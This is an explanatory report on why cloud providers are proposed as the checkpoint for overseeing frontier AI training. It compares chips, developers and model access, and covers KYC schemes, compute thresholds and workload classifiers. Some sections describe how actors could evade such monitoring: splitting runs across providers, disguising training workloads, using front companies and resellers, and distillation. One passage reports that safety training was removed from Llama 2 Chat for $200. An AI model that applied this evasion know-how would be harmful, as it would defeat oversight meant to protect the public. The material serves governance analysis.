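# Why Cloud Providers Are Proposed as the Checkpoint for AI Oversight, Compared with Chips, Developers and Model Access

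## The AI supply chain and its four possible checkpoints

The AI supply chain is the network of organizations that provide what an AI model needs, from the chips that do its calculations to the software through which people use it. A government that wants to know who is building powerful models, or to stop someone from building one, can intervene at several places in this network. A checkpoint is a point at which the law requires someone to check, record or refuse. The debate centers on four possible checkpoints: the AI chip, the data center that rents out computing power, the company that develops the model, and access to the finished model. The easiest way to see how they differ is to follow one model from the chip factory to its users.

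Real supply chains are more complicated than this account. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents for the business relationships of 36 large model developers and identified about 9,700 organizations. The paper describes the result as a network, because a company that supplies one partner often buys from another, and warns that it leaves out private deals. The main steps still follow the same order.

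### From the chip factory to the user

A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD owns the processor's design but usually has no factory, so it orders the chips from a manufacturer, mainly Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC prints the most advanced circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working AI chip. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market figures for 2025 in which TSMC did roughly 90 percent of this packaging, Taiwan had 92 percent of leading-edge chip fabrication and a single firm supplied about 86 percent of AI chips. These shares change from quarter to quarter. The designer and manufacturer supply a physical product, and neither needs to know which model it will train.

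The buyer then has to house, power, cool and connect the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips and notes that the upfront cost leads many developers to rent rather than build. They usually rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer gets raw computing capacity over a network and supplies its own software and data. The company that rents out this capacity, called a compute provider, owns or controls the machines.

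The largest general cloud companies are called hyperscalers. By Akimitsu's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63 percent of the cloud infrastructure market in 2025. This is a share of revenue from all kinds of cloud computing, so it is only a rough guide to who holds the AI chips. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are often called neoclouds.

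The developer can now train its model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. The result is a file of weights. Developers usually refine the model afterwards, for instance with human feedback on its answers, which takes much less computing power than the main training run. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a training run takes far more computing power than a single inference, but inference uses most of the total because so many people use the models. The same chips can often handle both training and inference.

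For some time after training a model, the developer may be its only user. Its staff can test the model, build products on it or use it in their own research without telling anyone outside. Sastry and colleagues observe that the US government typically learned of a new advanced model only when the developer announced it. If the developer rents its machines, however, the compute provider knows that something large is running.

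The developer can then release the model in two ways. It can offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. The weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner, and each customer has an account that the developer can close. The developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download and run this open-weight model, and the developer has no further dealings with the people who do. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026, according to Akimitsu, who cautions that one platform doesn't capture all use. Open-weight models still need chips, so a person who downloads a large one may become a compute provider's customer.

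### Counting compute

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It matters to regulators because the most capable models have tended to be those that used the most compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the amount used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in the 13 years to 2024.

Researchers count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Cloud companies bill in neither. They meter chip-hours, one chip-hour being one AI chip in use for one hour, and the conversion is a multiplication:

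total FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × chip speed in FLOP/s × share of that speed achieved

A developer that rents 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s but averages 40 percent of that, because it spends part of the time waiting for data and for other chips, the training run uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about three times the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act places additional duties on a model's developer. The provider knows the chip-hours from its invoices and the top speed from the manufacturer's data sheet, so it has to estimate only the percentage of top speed that the chips reach.

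### What a rule at each checkpoint would demand

| Checkpoint | Who carries the duty | What the rule demands | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Chip makers, exporters, owners | Obtain a license for certain sales, register who holds the chips, confirm where they are | At sale and afterwards |
| Cloud | Compute providers | Establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the compute for; keep records, report or refuse | Before and during the rental |
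| Developer | Companies that train models | Obtain a license or notify the government, test the model, admit auditors | Before, during and after training |
| Model access | Companies that offer or publish models | Verify users, limit what some of them can do, withhold the weights | From the first outside use |

Governments have already tried several of these checkpoints. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organizations. The ban governed who could possess the chips, but left open whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data center abroad. Lawyers call this remote access, which means using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the legality of remote access as unsettled until November 2026, when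 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against certain forms of it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chip exporters must now obtain records of the customer checks that foreign data centers carry out, so a chip rule now relies on a cloud rule.

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, was an early American version of the developer checkpoint. It required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. With a developer checkpoint, the regulated company knows the most about the model, and the government depends on what the company chooses to disclose unless someone else can confirm it.

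Restricting access to a finished model depends on controlling its trained weights, which are stored as a file. Sastry and colleagues class weights with data and algorithms as goods that people can easily copy and share, whereas only one party at a time can hold a given chip. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can turn users away, but it loses that ability once it publishes them.

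### Companies that occupy several layers

Some companies belong to all four groups in the table. Google designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three largest clouds, trains models at its subsidiary Google DeepMind and sells access to them. It also rents compute to Anthropic, a competing developer. Nvidia, the chip designer, is among the 36 model developers from which Cen and colleagues began their search. Meta owns large data centers and uses them mostly for its own work.

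The cloud checkpoint relies on customer verification, which presupposes a provider and a customer with separate interests. When Google trains a model on its own machines, there is no second party. Heim and colleagues respond that the duties should cover such companies too, so that a firm cannot escape them by calling its usage internal. But the company would then be keeping records about itself, which is close to what a rule for developers already requires. The weight of this objection depends on how many of the relevant developers rent their compute. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues found that a few companies owned sufficient compute while most AI developers relied on renting it, and that most major developers of large models were either subsidiaries of the hyperscalers or had "compute partnerships" with them.

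### The banking origin of customer verification

The idea of making a service provider check its customers on the government's behalf comes from anti-money-laundering rules, where it is called know-your-customer, or KYC. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial institutions to keep certain records and report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day. According to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, the act also requires them to report suspicious activity that might indicate money laundering or tax evasion. In 1989 the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes the international standards. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act strengthened the procedures for identifying customers, and 2003 regulations required each bank to run a customer identification program suited to its size and business.

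Under these rules, a bank must check customers' identities, find out which people ultimately own or control a company that opens an account, look more closely at customers who seem risky, and keep monitoring accounts after they are opened. The logic is that criminals need banks to move large sums, banks already see the transactions, and there are far fewer banks than bank customers. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities and must sometimes deny boarding.

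In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed applying this model to companies that rent out AI chips, with large amounts of compute taking the place of large sums of money. They report that banking regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade, few banks complied, and reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers then learned to split their deposits into amounts below $10,000, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime. An AI developer could try the same by dividing a project among several accounts or clouds. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, although a compute scheme confined to a few providers and their largest customers should cost much less.

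Proposals differ on which half of the banking model matters more, the customer's identity or the size of the transaction. Egan and Heim would set the threshold for checks at the amount of compute used for the leading models of the day, so that ordinary customers would notice nothing. A post on the technology blog Interconnected, written while the White House was preparing the 2023 executive order, argued that a threshold is the wrong trigger for keeping out foreign adversaries, because a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group or a blacklisted company running even a tiny workload. Both positions are reasonable for their own purpose, since enforcing sanctions requires checking every customer's name, however small the workload, while overseeing the most powerful models requires attention only to those who buy a great deal of compute.

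### Which layer first?

Several researchers would have a government with the staff and political support for only one of the four checkpoints start with the cloud, because of its position between the chip and the developer. Heim and colleagues argue that one provider typically serves several AI companies, and that its usage records show which few customers have projects large enough to concern a regulator. Egan and Heim add that a provider can cut off rented compute at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back an exported chip or control its later use. Both groups want cloud checks to supplement rules for developers, so that someone other than the developer can confirm what the developer reports.

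The best checkpoint may be different for agreements between rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, but that tracking chips is more useful for verifying a treaty, because a government determined to cheat could build a secret data center or spread one training run over many sites.

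## The argument for the cloud layer and the criteria behind it

The case for checking cloud customers rests on the broader claim that computing power is easier to regulate than anything else that goes into an AI model. Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that four properties make computing power a more practical target than data, algorithms, skilled people or finished models. Choosing between the chip and the cloud also depends on timing and reach.

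### Six criteria

Detectability is how easily an overseer can notice that the regulated thing exists or is in use. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, so it needs an industrial building, a large power supply and permits. An operator could still hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a data center doesn't show which programs run there.

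Excludability is how effectively an overseer can deny someone the regulated thing. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, but data and algorithms are hard to withdraw once published. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Quantifiability is how well a regulator can measure something in units that a rule can specify. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Talent has no comparable unit, since citation counts favor older researchers and vary by field.

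Supply chain concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers control the steps everyone needs. It makes the other three properties more useful, because an overseer has fewer suppliers to watch. It also tends to last, since the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute and its alternatives on these four properties. The ratings are their judgments and not measurements.

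| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The table supports regulating compute, but it doesn't show at what point to regulate it. A chip being shipped to a buyer and the same chip in a rented data center both count as compute, so they get the same ratings.

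One criterion is timing, meaning whether a checkpoint works before, during or after training. Sastry and colleagues expect any system to include rules on the use of finished models, but consider those rules inadequate alone against the most severe risks. A single copy of a model can run on little hardware, a thief can steal the weights, and a developer can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, because ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips. Another advantage of compute is that a developer must arrange it before training, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

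Reach is the share of relevant actors and activities that a checkpoint covers. A rule that is cheap and easy to enforce can still fail to cover the people the government worries about most.

### A secret training run

Suppose a well-funded group wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP without any government finding out. It would need about 32,000 of the chips from the earlier worked example, running for the same 90 days. They would draw roughly 41 megawatts, not counting cooling. Renting them would cost about $390 million at about $5.60 per chip-hour, the price Sastry and colleagues used in early 2024.

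If the group rents the chips, the cloud is the best checkpoint on almost every criterion. The provider knows how many chips it has allotted and can stop the run halfway through. If the group buys chips through front companies and installs them in its own building, no provider is involved and a cloud rule does not apply. The chip sale is then the last step that requires an outsider's agreement. However, the seller cannot switch the chips off later, and Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records to trace.

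A licensing rule for developers has the widest legal reach because it covers the group however it gets its compute. In practice, the group wouldn't apply for a license, and the government would need some other way to detect it. A rule on access to finished models wouldn't cover the group until it offered its model to someone.

A government should therefore choose the cloud if its priority is stopping a run in progress, and the chip if it is more worried about missing somebody, because even the chips that are rented out must first be sold. The two choices also affect each other. Barnett proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steering those buyers towards cloud access, which would bring more of the world's AI developers within reach of a cloud rule.

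### The argument in premises

The case for the cloud layer can now be written as an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous AI capability requires a great deal of compute.
2. The companies that supply this compute can see that someone is using it and can cut that user off.
3. These companies are few enough for a government to supervise.
4. The other layers do worse on these counts.
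5. Therefore the government should place the check at the supplier.

"Supplier" here has to mean the cloud provider, because a chip maker does not normally see how a chip is used after selling it. Whether providers see enough, and whether there are few enough of them, are open factual questions. These questions matter only if the first premise is true, because someone who could build a dangerous model on a few dozen chips would look to a provider like any other small customer.

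Barnett breaks this premise into two conditions that any training threshold depends on, either of which can fail without the other. Advanced models must require large clusters that someone monitors, and the models people can train below the threshold must be harmless.

The evidence for the premise comes mainly from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources used in training and the resulting performance. As developers add compute, data and parameters, a model's error at predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve. The curve is a less reliable guide to specific skills, which can appear suddenly, but developers have still invested heavily in scaling. The growth in training compute came mostly from higher spending, since Sastry and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys took two years or more to double.

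The same paper acknowledges an exception. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Because a specialized model of that size could be dangerous in biology, the 2023 executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

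### How fast the requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and data, but estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it falls by a factor of two to six each year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the decline at a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more.

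One of the more careful estimates is that of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of the research organization Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from a proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To find k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. This gave k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same C fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

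The result is sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of four, Llama 3.1 alone implies a factor of 20, and the full range runs from one (no decline) to 50. A second measure, which follows the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest scores, gives a factor of about nine.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It tracks the least compute anyone has used so far to reach a given capability. Its headline number depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels, so it is better read as an upper estimate. But catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a government that wants to keep an existing capability from spreading.

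Applied to the secret training run, which needs 32,000 chips today, these rates have very different consequences:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 1% of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 5,400 | 890 | 150 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 540 | 9 | Fewer than 1 | 1.1 years |

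The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant and apply equally to large and small training runs. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test the second assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from the growth of compute itself, because some algorithms improve efficiency mainly in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an imaginary algorithm that is twice as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10^25. A group with few chips would gain little from such an algorithm, and progress might slow if compute stopped growing.

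Barnett (2025) gives evidence on the other side in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can invent a method on eight chips that is useful only on ten thousand. So a small group may not get the full yearly discount, but a government can't rely on compute limits to stop the discount from growing.

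### Capability added after training

Another objection is that training is no longer the only way to make a model more capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish improvements to the model itself from what they call non-model gains. A developer or user can let a model reason for longer or try a problem many times, which takes more compute at inference. They can also build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to divide up work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

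These gains let smaller models compete with larger ones. Goemans and colleagues cite a repeated-sampling method that let a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's larger o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is "empirically false at the frontier". He suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that samples and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a developer could reach the same capability while staying far below a training-compute threshold.

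Ansari's objection is strong against rules that count only training compute, such as the EU's. It is weaker against the first premise, that dangerous capability requires a lot of compute, because inference uses compute too. Barnett points out that if a small model becomes dangerous only when it runs on thousands of chips, its user probably still needs a large cluster. A cloud rule could cover that use if it counted all chip-hours rather than only those used for training.

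This answer works less well for scaffolds, because they can be cheap and instructions for building one spread freely. But Goemans and colleagues observe that complex scaffolds can gain more from a better base model, so the most capable system may still be built on an expensive model. They also consider that the base model may remain the main constraint on performance. They answer that rules for models remain useful but should be combined with rules for systems, companies and cloud deployment.

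### Using compute that someone else paid for

The secret group could also avoid the large training run by starting from another developer's work. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the original cost. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute used in the final training run may be a poor measure of all the compute that contributed to the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation among the ways around a compute threshold.

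Open-weight models make the shortcut even easier. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips, and the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Such models can also be cheap to modify. In an experiment described by Sastry and colleagues, researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which then answered most requests for harmful information.

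Both routes start from a powerful model that took a large amount of compute to train, and a cloud check could have noticed that training. The premise therefore holds for the first developer but not for people who copy or modify its model, and checking their cloud accounts for large purchases would reveal nothing.

A developer could also split one training run over several sites. The total compute would stay large, so the first premise would still hold, but each provider might see too little of it to notice the run. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues still called massively decentralized training technically infeasible. Barnett reports that both frontier companies and smaller groups have continued to publish methods for efficient distributed training, and cites work on Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters,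 monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he expects that skilled adversaries could evade the traffic checks.

### How much of the premise holds in late 2026

The usual reply to these objections is that governments should worry most about new capabilities, which still tend to appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. Heim and colleagues argue that a small number of developers will probably build the most capable models as long as more compute keeps bringing better results. So far the trend has continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the leading developers have been using more compute even as they get more out of each unit.

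Ho and colleagues roughly estimate how much this extra compute contributes. On their capability scale, leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 with compute held fixed. By these central estimates, a developer that could not increase its compute would still make a little over half of the frontier's yearly progress. But the fixed-compute estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so compute growth could account for most of the gain or very little of it.

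Defenders of thresholds also point out that governments can revise them, and Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year. But whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A government has to raise it as training runs grow if it wants to keep watching only the leading developers, and one proposal that Ansari cites would move the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. But it has to lower the threshold every year to keep watching everyone who can reproduce a particular dangerous capability. At the sixfold rate, the 10^26 training run would need only 150 chips after three years, and renting them would cost about $1.8 million at the 2024 price. A check at that level would cover many universities and small companies.

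The first premise is still reasonable for new general capabilities and their first developers, but too strong as a claim about dangerous capability in general. At the rates in the table, a cloud check that catches the first large training run would give a government about one to four years before others could match the result with a hundredth of the compute. But if the first developer publishes the weights, others can have the capability the same day.

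## What a cloud provider can see and stop

Overseeing AI through cloud providers depends on their being able to notice large-scale compute use and cut off the user. Providers can measure how much compute a customer uses, because they have to count chips and hours to bill for them. Governments also want to know who used the compute and what for. Providers are less reliable at identifying the user than at measuring the amount, and least reliable at determining the purpose.

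### Egan and Heim's scheme step by step

Egan and Heim's proposal starts with the customer's identity. A company that wants to rent a very large amount of compute would give the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, along with the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or hold at least 25 percent of it). The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and look into anyone the customer plans to sublet it to.

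The provider then counts the customer's chip-hours, converts them into FLOP and compares the total with a government threshold. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold give the provider time to finish the identity check, and a customer that reaches the threshold without passing the check loses access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers stay far below the threshold and frontier developers go far above it. They also doubt that anyone could reach the threshold unnoticed. An order for thousands of connected chips costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team, which already wants to know whether the customer can pay.

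The provider also checks customers for warning signs that the government has specified. Some require only a name search, such as checking the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organizations that nobody may supply with certain American goods without a license. Others require judgment, such as an unclear source of money, directors with posts at research institutions in a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider reports customers that show these signs and keeps records of whom it served and whom it turned away.

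The identity check only establishes who the customer is, so refusing a customer requires a further rule. Egan and Heim would change the export rules so that a provider needs a license before it supplies compute above the threshold to anyone on the Entity List. Providers could later use the same check to enforce other conditions, such as proof that a developer follows cybersecurity standards.

### Four roles for the provider

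Heim and colleagues give the provider a broader job with four roles. As a securer, it protects its customers' models and data from theft. The usual guards, locks and firewalls work against opportunistic thieves but, according to the paper, are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

As a record keeper, the provider stores information about customers and their usage, which investigators can consult after an accident or a crime. As a verifier, it checks customers' claims. A developer might say that it used its compute to train several small models and therefore did not have to notify the government of a large one. The provider can compare that claim with the pattern of use. As an enforcer, it can slow a customer's work, reduce the number of chips the customer can use, or close the account.

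Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty. A provider could keep most of its records to itself and hand them over only when it suspects a violation or receives a legal order.

Providers are more ready for some of these roles than others. They already keep usage records and close accounts, and Heim and colleagues think providers could probably verify the identity of their largest customers too. But a provider can't yet block one model while leaving the customer's other work alone, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data to find that model.

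### Why rented access is a more precise lever

In a December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan also compare renting chips with selling them. They argue that controls on chip sales have to be blunt. A Chinese company that buys a handful of advanced chips gains little, but many such purchases can end up in one large cluster, so a rule on sales has to ban small purchases to prevent large clusters.

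A cloud provider can allow small uses of computing power and stop large ones, because it meters each customer's use, grants access for a limited time and can withdraw that access at any point. A government can also change the conditions of access quickly when a new risk appears or relations with another country get worse.

Heim and Egan used this flexibility to argue against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected American developers to build each new generation of models first, so the US government would learn of a new danger in time to restrict access. This plan depends on the United States keeping its lead and on officials acting quickly.

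Withdrawing access also can't undo the work a customer has already done. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so a customer who loses access near the end may keep an almost finished model and complete it elsewhere. Stopping a run is therefore most useful in its first days, when the provider has the least evidence about it. The cloud's advantage over chips as a checkpoint may also shrink if manufacturers learn to build usage controls into the chips, which Heim and Egan mention as a subject of ongoing research.

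### A training run as an invoice

Suppose a customer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold of the 2023 executive order, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

On 100,000 chips this takes about 29 days. At the 2024 price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $390 million, or about $140 million at a negotiated price of $2. At either price, the provider's sales staff would know the customer well.

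If the government set the threshold at this level, the 50 percent warning would come after about two weeks and the 80 percent warning after 23 days. The customer would reach the threshold less than six days later, leaving little time to trace the owners of a foreign holding company. The provider should therefore check a customer of this size before signing the contract. The warnings are more useful for customers who start small and keep extending their orders.

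A provider can count chip-hours exactly but can only estimate how many FLOP they represent. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run needs about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of their top speed. That comes to 130 million chip-hours, nearly twice the figure above. If each chip's top speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, the run would need only 82 million chip-hours at 34 percent, so they must have assumed a slower chip or included a margin. Two honest providers could disagree just as widely about the same customer unless the regulator told them what speed to assume.

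A customer's total compute also overstates how much went into training any single model. Egan and Heim note that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a project's compute to two to four times that of the final training run. A customer that used 69 million chip-hours may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of 10^26 FLOP. Because the total is only an upper limit, a provider can use it to rule out most customers but not to prove that one crossed a threshold.

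### What the records show

Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider could use by how hard it is for a customer to falsify:

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Who claims to be renting | Yes, much of it |
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly or not at all |
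| Power draw and traffic between servers | Whether the machines are working on one task, and roughly what kind | Partly, by running the task less efficiently |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | How much compute the task actually used | Partly, by running the task less efficiently |
| Code, training data and model settings | What the model is learning | Providers do not normally collect this |

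A cloud provider's records are most trustworthy on how much computing a customer uses and least trustworthy on who the customer is. This is a problem for customer verification, whose main purpose is to establish identity. For example, a provider can count a front company's chip-hours exactly and still attribute them to the wrong people.

The last row also limits which rules a provider can help enforce. For instance, a provider couldn't have determined when the executive order's lower threshold for biological models applied, because power draw and chip-hours don't show whether a model is learning from DNA sequences or novels. The provider can ask the customer, but it has to trust the answer.

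Some customers make their data unreadable to the provider. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt stored data, in some cases with keys that only the customer holds. All three also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it, so the provider's own staff can't read it.

The same technology could eventually help a regulator. The protected hardware can produce a signed statement about the work done inside it, such as confirmation that the customer ran a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The techniques would also depend on the customer's cooperation.

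### Telling training from other work

A provider that can't read a customer's code may still be able to infer what kind of work the customer is doing. Large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips busy fairly steadily, with regular patterns of data exchange between chips and little internet traffic. Running a model to answer users' questions produces a different pattern. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of usage data to improve their service.

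Researchers have trained software to recognize these patterns. The best-known results use a public MIT data set of readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it reached 95 percent accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten types of model. Heim and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy in a commercial data center, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than customers use.

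Even 95 percent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs that the law requires it to report, and its classifier is wrong about 5 percent of the reportable jobs and 5 percent of the rest. It would find 19 of the 20 but would also wrongly flag about 500 others. If the provider first set aside every job too small to matter and had only 40 left, the same classifier would produce one false alarm. The provider can therefore do most of the useful sorting by order size, which it can read from the invoice.

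Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider first identify customers with enough hardware for a frontier training run, verify who they are and ask what they're doing. The provider would then use the classifier to check their answers, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases.

A customer can disguise a training run, for example by using unusual number formats or a deliberately inefficient program. This wastes compute, and on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the waste might be too expensive for a company, though a government might gladly pay for it. Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work against deliberate evasion, and that classifiers become less accurate when a customer divides training among several providers.

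The patterns will also change as honest developers adopt new methods. Some newer training methods have a model write large numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, so part of the training looks like ordinary use of the model. A classifier that detects training would need regular retraining on current examples.

### Hidden users and divided runs

Resale is probably the hardest problem for an identity check, because a company that really exists and pays its bills may pass the compute on to someone else. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask about subletting and watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose. They also suggest that officials themselves investigate some customers, which is practical as long as very few customers buy this much compute. Heim and colleagues add that AI tools may make it easier to forge identity papers and business documents.

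A customer can also divide a run among providers. Each provider can easily add up the chips a customer uses across its own data centers, but it can't see the customer's accounts with other providers. In the example above, a customer who split the 69 million chip-hours equally among three providers would use 23 million at each and never reach the 50 percent warning.

Heim and colleagues reply that evasion gets harder as models grow. Each generation has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer splitting the next generation's training between providers to stay under a threshold just above today's models would need more than ten of them. Few companies could supply enough chips, and coordinating them without attracting notice would be difficult. This argument applies to a developer aiming far beyond the threshold, but much less to one who wants a model only slightly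 above it or is content to copy last year's capability with less compute.

Providers could catch some of this by measuring the rate of use as well as the total. A customer who trains for ten days with one provider and then moves to another still needs 100,000 connected chips each time, and either provider would notice that. If the customer instead uses several providers at once, each hosts a smaller cluster, so the providers would have to compare their customers to detect the combined use.

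A method called private set intersection would let them do this without exchanging complete customer lists, because it reveals only the names that appear on both. Competition law may still be an obstacle, since it restricts what rival companies can tell each other about their business. Egan and Heim cite an encouraging precedent from 2014, when the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause legal problems.

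This oversight assumes that providers want to check their customers. Few companies would want to lose a customer who spends $390 million, and some providers have invested in the developers they would be checking. Heim and colleagues think such partners have unusually strong incentives to cover for each other. They propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, spot checks and possibly licenses for the providers themselves. Egan and Heim concede that a regulator may struggle to tell when a provider has failed to do its checks, because the provider knows far more about its own machines than the regulator does.

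### Privacy and the US Constitution

Governments may also face legal limits on how far they can require cloud providers to monitor customers. In the US, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply to private companies, but courts can treat a company as the government's agent if it searches mainly on the government's behalf.

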